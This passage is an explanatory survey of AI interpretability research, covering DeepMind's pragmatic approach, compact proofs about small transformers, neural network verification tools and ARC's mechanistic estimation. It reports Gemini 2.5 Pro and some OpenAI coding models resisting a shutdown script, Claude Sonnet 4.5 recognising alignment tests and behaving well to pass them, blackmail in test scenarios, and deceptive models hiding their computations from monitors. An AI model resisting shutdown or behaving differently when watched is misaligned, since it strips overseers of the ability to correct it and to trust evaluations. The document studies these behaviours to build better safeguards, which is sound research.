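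The team also thinks networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. It believes all of the field's successes came from the clear structure and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. It is willing to use methods that ignore the messy part or only limit its influence. Hendrycks and Hiscott would say that this gives up on the edge cases. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clear part, but he says he can't be sure. If he is wrong, methods that ignore the messy part could miss those abilities.

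The team now starts with a goal for future systems and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they never had to look at its activations. That explanation didn't fit every model, because Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

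The team concedes that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering, but it doesn't want everyone else to stop. It considers reverse engineering one bet among several and wants people to judge that work by what it achieves on tasks.

### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which measured a misalignment rate of 0% when it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore tried to stop it from believing that it was being tested.

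They used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how simple the method was. The researchers took a pair of prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other of "you are talking to a real user", and computed the difference between the activations:

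v = h(test) − h(real user).

They then reran the alignment tests while subtracting this vector, replacing each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the intervention. The measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Despite the research effort put into them, sparse autoencoders did no better than one pair of prompts.

This is good evidence that the score of 0% was misleading, but 8% isn't necessarily the model's true rate. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being in a test. The vector might also contain other concepts, including some related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but says it is important to check. The team is also unsure whether the vector represents tests or something more like fictional scenarios.

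Lindsey's team couldn't settle the matter by reading the model's output. Several steering vectors removed all mention of tests from the output without making the model more likely to commit blackmail in a test scenario. If researchers picked the vector that produced the most blackmail, they would select for the result they wanted to measure.

The case shows that people can correct a serious error in a safety test with very little understanding of the model. But if they knew exactly what the vector represents, they would also know how far to trust the 8%. By DeepMind's own definitions, the project wasn't interpretability, because it used the model's internals mainly to control the model rather than to explain it. It is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

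### Do task metrics crowd out understanding?

In the May 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that pragmatic interpretability is likely to stop producing understanding. He distinguishes between judging research by whether it reveals something real about how a model works and judging it by whether a method improves a chosen metric, such as the rate of deception. Under the pragmatic approach, work on a model's internals has to compete with simpler methods that take less effort. The projects that survive will be those that do best on the chosen metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

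Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a kind of activation verbalizer. The developers warn that the verbalizer may describe things the activations do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. Yogesh thinks such a tool may fail on both scoreboards. But one example can't establish a trend, and he offers no evidence that researchers have dropped better work because of it.

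*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly anticipates the criticism. A task can test understanding, as when researchers search a model for a hidden goal that colleagues planted. Researchers can also predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour and see whether they are right. But even a good task can have shortcuts. In the hidden-goal exercise, the investigators had access to a collection of documents that included those used to plant the goal, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

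A commenter under DeepMind's announcement raised a related worry about curiosity, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Someone else replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

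The Sonnet 4.5 work is the best example in favor of judging research by objective tasks, but it is slightly awkward for DeepMind's team because the researchers weren't following a task. They began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its users as real. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way.

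DeepMind's later work only partly supports the critics. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the company's wider AGI safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production". Josh Engels and his colleagues on the interpretability team have built very simple AI agents that find differences in behaviour between models, which doesn't require understanding what causes them. But researchers who no longer expect to understand everything in a model are still trying to understand more of it. Nanda, for example, has helped to introduce the R-lens, a tool that gives clearer readings of what a model represents in its earlier layers.

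### Neither method will be highly reliable

Nanda also doubts that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he used to think it could. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". A deceptive AI can fake good behaviour, but Nanda argues that trusting only its internals for this reason holds tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

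Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answer to check their findings against. They might find evidence of deception, but it is very hard to show that a model isn't deceptive. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%. A capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with the available tools.

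He therefore wants several layers of defence, including detectors that read activations and take little compute, AI systems that check written reasoning, and tests that give the model a staged opportunity to misbehave. The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases would together miss only 0.1%, which would meet his standard. If all three miss the same cases, together they still miss 10%. A model that can recognise a test and disguise its reasoning could easily be one of those cases, so adding more imperfect methods doesn't by itself make the defence highly reliable.

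Nanda's forecast covers only what human researchers can achieve with anything like current methods. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research. They might make unexpected breakthroughs, or inspect every feature in detail, which no human team could do. He thinks this could well happen before superintelligence arrives, but he suspects that even then the systems would be better used for other work, such as helping people supervise other AI systems.

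## The case for turning understanding into proofs

Nanda's question of whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% has no answer yet, because there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage. One proposal is to measure understanding by what it helps researchers prove. Anyone can find out how well a small model performs by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands how the model works should be able to establish nearly as much with less computation. A compact proof is a formal proof about a network's performance that uses knowledge of how the network works to be shorter than checking every input. On this view, shortening such a proof shows that an explanation is valuable.

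Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Jason Gross, who led the work, had previously helped to verify encryption code for secure websites. He says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that he first wanted proofs about networks. Since these are very hard to get, he came to value them more as a way of grading explanations.

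### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task, Max-of-K, is to find the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment K is four and each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The team trained 151 transformers on this task, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training). Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. On average they get 99.92% of all inputs right, although they were trained on less than 2.5% of them.

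The team found that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the head attends to 25 almost 500 times as much as to 20. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this is a problem only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one in 7,000 inputs.

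The theorems all have the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". Each proof combines a program that computes b from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b can't be higher than the true accuracy. The argument is short and the same for every model, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The time people spend studying the network or searching for the proof doesn't count.

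A trivial proof shows that accuracy is at least 0% and requires no computation. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and gives the exact accuracy. Researchers could get a result in between without any understanding by running the model on half of the inputs, which would guarantee about 50% accuracy, so an explanation has to do better than that.

The team's "cubic" proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, does much better. To cover the input 12, 50, 31, 20, it checks simpler inputs with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. Because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, the team could prove that if a model of this design gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it also gets the original right. There are at most 64³,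 or about 260,000, combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, and each helps to cover many inputs. The proof also uses the finding that order hardly matters, by assuming the most harmful effect of position instead of trying every order.

The "sub-cubic" proofs use the rest of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so these proofs treat them as a group and assume the most harmful one is always present.

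| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | none | 0% |
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The gap exists because the proof can't rule out failures on some inputs, even though the models don't fail on them.

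### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The team wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and seemed to require more understanding. To measure understanding, the team counted the values that each proof has to compute because the explanation does not determine them. The brute-force proof has about a billion, the cubic proof has 16,000 and most of the sub-cubic proofs have 8,000 or fewer.

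More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the head's attention scores with a simple approximation that depends only on the size of the number attended to. The better this approximation fits one of the 151 models, the tighter the bound tends to be, without making the proof longer. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation between models. This is decent evidence that proofs can be used to grade explanations, but only for one toy task and one kind of approximation.

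However, bounds are comparable only between proofs of similar length. Across all the strategies, more understanding goes with worse bounds, because the team used its understanding to shorten the proofs and lost some accuracy each time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical paper on what makes a good explanation of a network, treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of simplicity, and notes that the two are in tension.

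### What an explanation has to compress

Gross describes mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of models. The explanation to be compressed covers how the model behaves on every input, not just its code. The Max-of-4 model is small, with 8,320 weights, but the explanation that requires no insight, a record of everything the model computes on every input, is 140 trillion operations long.

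The difference is much larger for longer inputs. A model of the same width that finds the largest of 20 numbers needs only about 500 more weights, but brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, and compressing the file of weights would not reduce that number. Gross and colleagues put it at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Their cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% for such models.

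Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model, but they compare it with the weights. If Gross is right, an explanation could be longer than the weights and still greatly compress the model's behaviour. That would not make it easier to read. A person can follow the argument behind the cubic proof, but nobody will work through its 34 million operations by hand.

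Language models have far too many possible prompts to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any reliable checker that treats a model as a black box may, in the worst case, have to try every input. A feasible proof must therefore use some structure in the model or in the set of inputs the proof covers.

### Structureless error

The main obstacle Gross's team found is structureless error, meaning small leftover effects that look like noise and that nobody knows how to combine except by assuming the worst case. Suppose a network scores the right answer 3 points above the runner-up, and the explanation leaves out a hundred parts that each change this lead by between −0.1 and 0.1. If the changes are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total will rarely be larger than 1.2. But a proof has to allow for all hundred reducing the lead, by 10 points in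 total, so it can't show that the network gives the right answer.

Errors grow even faster when parts are multiplied. In the Max-of-4 models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). After the team removed the main patterns from one model's matrices, the leftovers changed the difference between any two scores by at most 1.85. This is harmless, since raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 in the same units. But calculating the 1.85 means multiplying the leftover matrices in full, which a shorter proof needs to avoid. When the team instead bounded each matrix separately and multiplied the bounds, the possible error rose to 43, enough to reverse the order of numbers six apart. With the measure of matrix size that takes the least computation, it rose to 2,732, several times the difference in score between 0 and 63. A cleverer method reduced it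 to 5.67, but only by using more of the matrices' structure.

Errors also grow when a proof discards information about how two quantities are related. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results. The x₂ cancels, so the output is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps only the range of each intermediate result, −2 to 2, will conclude that the output lies between −4 and 4. In tests on small image classifiers, a method that discards some of this information gave upper bounds about 4 units looser than a more precise method for a four-layer network, and 750 units looser for a six-layer one.

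### From toy tasks towards language models

A follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), studied small networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group into a third, as when adding five hours to nine o'clock gives two o'clock. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand such networks, but the paper found a lot of structure they had missed. Compact proofs supported its more complete explanation for a large fraction of the models. Many of the models for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation, so the proofs were a useful test of whether the explanation was right, and the failures were not just due to weak proofs.

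So far people had written a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-authored, describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of many layers at once. The proof first calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder described it perfectly. It then has to limit how far the real activations could be from the crosscoder's version. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the error after the next is at most

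K·ε + t,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error that the crosscoder makes at that layer. With K = 2 and t = 0.1, an error that starts at zero could reach 0.7 after three layers and more than 100 after ten.

Features interact because a neuron never outputs less than zero, so its response to two features together isn't simply the sum of its responses to each. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not yet for the full model.

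Other researchers have started to prove properties of the interpretability tools themselves. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words in sentences with synonyms and considered whole regions of activations around the results. They bounded how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could be from GPT-2's activations anywhere in such a region. The errors were larger in later layers, and direct attacks found the same trend, so the trend wasn't just due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one autoencoder to account for the bound reduced its maximum possible error by about 90%.

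Even so, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that each would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. The instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful description of an unstable model will be unstable too. Ladner and Althoff also had to treat each layer separately, because their verifier does not yet scale to the full model.

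*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to carry guarantees through successive layers of models up to the size of GPT-2. It uses the rescaling step in transformers, which fixes the overall size of a list of activations and so limits how large any one of them can be, whatever errors came before. This step shows how known structure can stop errors from growing without limit, though the limit may be too loose to prove anything interesting.

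### What verification tools can handle now

General-purpose verifiers don't need an explanation of the network. Given a network and a property, they try to prove that the property holds or find a counterexample. The usual property is local robustness, for example that a classifier will give the same answer for a given photograph if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Most of the best tools calculate a range of possible values for each layer. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and try again. The number of cases can double with every neuron they split on. For standard networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

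Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The sizes of the largest networks make the tools look more powerful than they are. The 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier, and each question about it concerns small changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. Another network, with up to 68 million parameters, has only five inputs. The vision transformers, which are more like language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-1. The competition does include a text task, but the network to be verified has about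 4,000 parameters and classifies sentences that a language model, which does not have to be verified, has already turned into lists of numbers.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. In a separate test of six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. General-purpose tools can sometimes answer narrow questions about large image networks, but they are far from proving how a chatbot behaves in every conversation.

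### Would AI systems that write proofs change this?

The competition also gives some reason for optimism. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Writing a verifier is different from finding a compact proof, but both take a lot of expert work, and AI systems can do some of that work.

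Proofs are also a good target for AI systems that interpret other models. Gross's example is OpenAI's work in which one GPT model labeled the neurons of another. It is hard to know how far to trust such labels. If an AI system produced a proof instead, people could grade it by its length and the tightness of its bound, and an explanation that merely sounds convincing wouldn't improve the grade. The search for a proof could take any amount of time, since only the time needed to check the proof counts.

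Gross told AXRP that he had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling up. One idea is to train networks a little further so that noise with no function disappears. Noise from circuits that do useful work elsewhere is harder to handle. A network may store features along directions that are nearly at right angles and so barely interfere, but checking this normally means comparing every pair of directions. Gross suggests rearranging the directions systematically so that a general argument covers all the pairs at once.

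AI systems can only find short proofs if they exist. Gross and colleagues themselves speculate that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a better mathematician wouldn't help, and developers would have to change the network, which can make it less accurate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that training a transformer under a global limit on how strongly its output can react to its input sacrifices too much accuracy for very weak guarantees. One of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust classified 83.5% of normal images correctly, but it was provably correct under tiny changes for only 66%.

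Another objection is that average accuracy is the wrong thing to prove. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said that people worried about rare disasters care about the worst cases. Gross replied that his proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so researchers could give dangerous cases more weight or try to show that no bad input exists. He admitted that the bounds might be much worse. Researchers would also have to define the dangerous behaviour formally, which is far harder than defining the largest of four numbers.

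The checking can also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. The compact proofs also have a gap, because their general argument is written on paper and assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers.

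The strongest reason for doubt is that compact proofs depend on the understanding they are supposed to measure. The Max-of-K models were simple enough to explain before anyone wrote a proof, and the team says the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The team also says that whether the approach can work for larger models is an open question, and that the answer largely depends on whether interpretability itself can work for them. I expect proofs to be useful for exposing bad explanations of small models well before they guarantee anything about large ones.

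ARC, which funded the work, regards proof as too strict a standard. Gross and colleagues also suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of assuming the worst case, may be one way around structureless error.

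## The case for explanations that machines check and no one reads

A proof about a network has to cover every way the network's parts could combine, even when most of those combinations never happen. The Alignment Research Center wants to drop this requirement. It is looking for heuristic explanations, which are mathematical estimates of a network's behaviour. These estimates assume only the structure that has been pointed out so far, and they change when more is found. One algorithm would find the explanation and another would use it to answer questions, so nobody would need to read it.

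### Assuming there is no more structure

ARC gave up on proof mainly because a lack of structure is very hard to prove. Each digit from 0 to 9 seems to make up a tenth of the digits of π, but ARC lists a proof of this among the problems that mathematicians consider out of reach. Treating the digits as random gives one tenth immediately. The same is true of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random.

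Interpretability researchers already reason like this. In an image classifier, a neuron that detects curves may excite another curve detector in a later layer. To prove how the later neuron behaves, researchers would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" somewhere else that cancels the effect. In practice, they assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one. ARC wants to formalize this reasoning mathematically. The resulting estimates could still be badly wrong if the search for structure missed something.

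ARC now usually calls these estimates "mechanistic". Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word, but offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimate should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network's known structure suggests that its average output is 0, but testing 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs gives an output of 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing found so far gives a reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100.

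This strictness is meant to deal with deceptive models, which can fool any method that generalises from tests. Winer adds that if a model is broken into simple pieces, the pieces must also be independent enough that they can't "conspire", because many neurons together can be deceptive even though no single neuron can.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC compares explanations by surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a fact still is to someone who has the explanation. The unit is the bit. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The aim is to minimise

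total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The explanation itself becomes more surprising whenever it relies on something that could have turned out differently. The two terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but the terms have the same unit, so they can be added.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each reduce the same eight inputs to one value, using seven AND and OR gates with some NOT gates in between. A final OR gate combines the two values. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit always seems to output TRUE.

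Without any explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could equally well have produced TRUE or FALSE. This makes one bit of surprise per input:

0 + 256 = 256 bits.

A very simple explanation points out that the last gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this costs one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which makes each TRUE much less surprising:

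1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. For the eight pairs of connections nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. For the seven later pairs, either both have one or neither does. These are 15 coincidences, at one bit each. As a result, the two halves start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. Whenever the values pass through a pair of matching gates, the opposition survives if one gate is an AND and the other an OR, and disappears if both are the same. Nobody has pointed out any pattern in these gates yet, so the estimate halves the correlation at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. Values that tend to differ are less likely to both be FALSE, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125:

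16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds seven coincidences and seven bits. Now the opposition never fades. The bottom half always computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the last gate always outputs TRUE:

23 + 0 = 23 bits.

Only this last explanation is also a proof. The step before it added 15 bits of explanation and reduced the remaining surprise by barely more than 15 bits. A search that kept only clear improvements might have discarded the pattern of NOT gates, which the full explanation depends on. ARC hopes to find explanations with gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train networks, and that will be difficult if many of the necessary steps bring so little net improvement.

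Surprise accounting can also indicate when to stop looking. The person who designed the circuit chose the top half at random and then built its opposite, so there was no more structure to find. For a trained network, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* defines full understanding as an estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. The smallest network it discusses has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, making about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation has a total surprise of around 40 bits. Eighteen are for the signs and relative sizes of numbers in the network, and 22 are for two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within about one part in 2,000. Training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal, so ARC is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands this network.

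This is a much clearer standard than whether an explanation satisfies its readers. But ARC has described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details, and counting the bits of optimisation behind a large model would be much harder than counting gates.

### What the estimates are for

Winer describes how ARC hopes to use such explanations to make a powerful AI safe. An algorithm would monitor the model's training and record structure as it forms. An estimator would use this record to calculate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and developers would train the model to make that estimate as low as possible. They could do this without ever seeing a catastrophic output in testing.

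*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose another AI system judges an output catastrophic when three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million cases, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by testing whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

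The example also shows how much the estimate depends on the explanation. If the explanation missed a mechanism that always made the three conditions occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano says the plan rests on two big bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose a programmer expects an algorithm to solve 1% of random puzzles and it solves 99%. Christiano argues that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the process well enough to calculate the approximate result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this idea the no-coincidence principle. Machine learning is the obvious exception so far. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems,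 but they can't calculate the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex, and he considers this bet "very likely" to be right.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is more doubtful. As he describes it, ARC needs the explanation to be not much longer than the statement it explains. This seems to work for many famous conjectures. For example, a short argument that treats the primes as random makes it convincing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. But the ARC team found no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true. ARC therefore has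 to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has noticed, which Matolcsi considers an awkward basis for a safety plan.

Christiano's second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it can find the explanations too. He gives this less than even odds. The history of mathematics is fairly weak evidence for it, because mathematicians mostly study phenomena that can be stated briefly, while a network's behaviour may depend on billions of weights.

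Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the approach is worth trying, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

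### Early tests

One of ARC's first tests used the Max-of-K model from the work on compact proofs. Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the figures the proofs could guarantee. This is to be expected, because an estimate can treat small, apparently unrelated errors as mostly canceling, although it then comes without a guarantee.

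ARC also tried low-probability estimation, or estimating how often a model produces a very rare output. Sampling is nearly useless for this, because 10,000 random prompts will probably never produce an output that occurs once in a million. Red-teaming, or searching deliberately for prompts that cause the output, can work much better. It could still fail if the model produced the output only when something like a hash function of the prompt had a particular value, since finding such a prompt might be infeasible. A heuristic explanation could treat the hash as random and calculate the probability without finding the prompt.

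ARC tested several methods on transformers with one to four layers. Those inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but not methods that search for suitable inputs, as Jacob Hilton of ARC reports in the talk *Low probability estimation*. The cases in which searching has to fail are still theoretical.

### Trying to beat random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more specific goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output by running it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of the network's weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well in about the same computing time.

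The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some facts are just chance. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 inputs that should output 1 50% of the time but does so only 49% of the time. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. A good explanation would show that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, but it wouldn't explain the 49%, which is chance. The estimator would have to check the combinations, which is only a little more efficient than random sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

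An "explanation" could simply state the right answer to a question about the network. To prevent this, the full version of ARC's principle requires one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions, so the explanation has to contain something more general.

ARC has so far done best on problems with no learned parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula.

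The most impressive result concerns MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed. It tracks the average of each activation, then how pairs of activations vary together, then relationships among three or four at once. In a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, there are no relationships beyond pairs. The distribution in a wide random network stays close to Gaussian, so the algorithm gets a good estimate even if it ignores the more complicated relationships.

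For networks of a fixed depth and width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, partly because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

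The advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm estimated some probabilities as low as around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Those probabilities are 100 times too low for sampling to be useful with the same amount of computation. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

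However, a random network hasn't learned anything, so it is the case where assuming no structure works best. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Training can make a few complicated relationships between activations very important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. In 2025, ARC made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but did not fully solve even that case.

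Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

ARC's results on fully trained networks are still very limited. The largest AlgZoo model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling with a mechanistic estimate for a model with 432 parameters. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks".

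ARC has also had to give up a stronger version of its conjecture, that mechanistic estimators could always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and these numbers have an infinite sum. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator's error always falls fast enough for the corresponding sum to be finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that this is true for several kinds of problem but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The result doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to match sampling. But the stronger conjecture was fairly modest, since it would have meant only a logarithmic speedup, so its failure is a reason for caution about claims that cover every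 possible computation.

### Why does "Obama" follow "Barack"?

Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends three posts by Matolcsi for understanding the objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network has simply picked up from its training data.

If someone types "Barack", GPT-2 will probably continue with "Obama". The full explanation is that a man with that name became president of the United States, which in turn has political and economic causes. The network contains none of this history, so within its weights it is an unexplained fact that one word usually follows the other. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities, and thinks they are the most likely reason ARC's project would fail.

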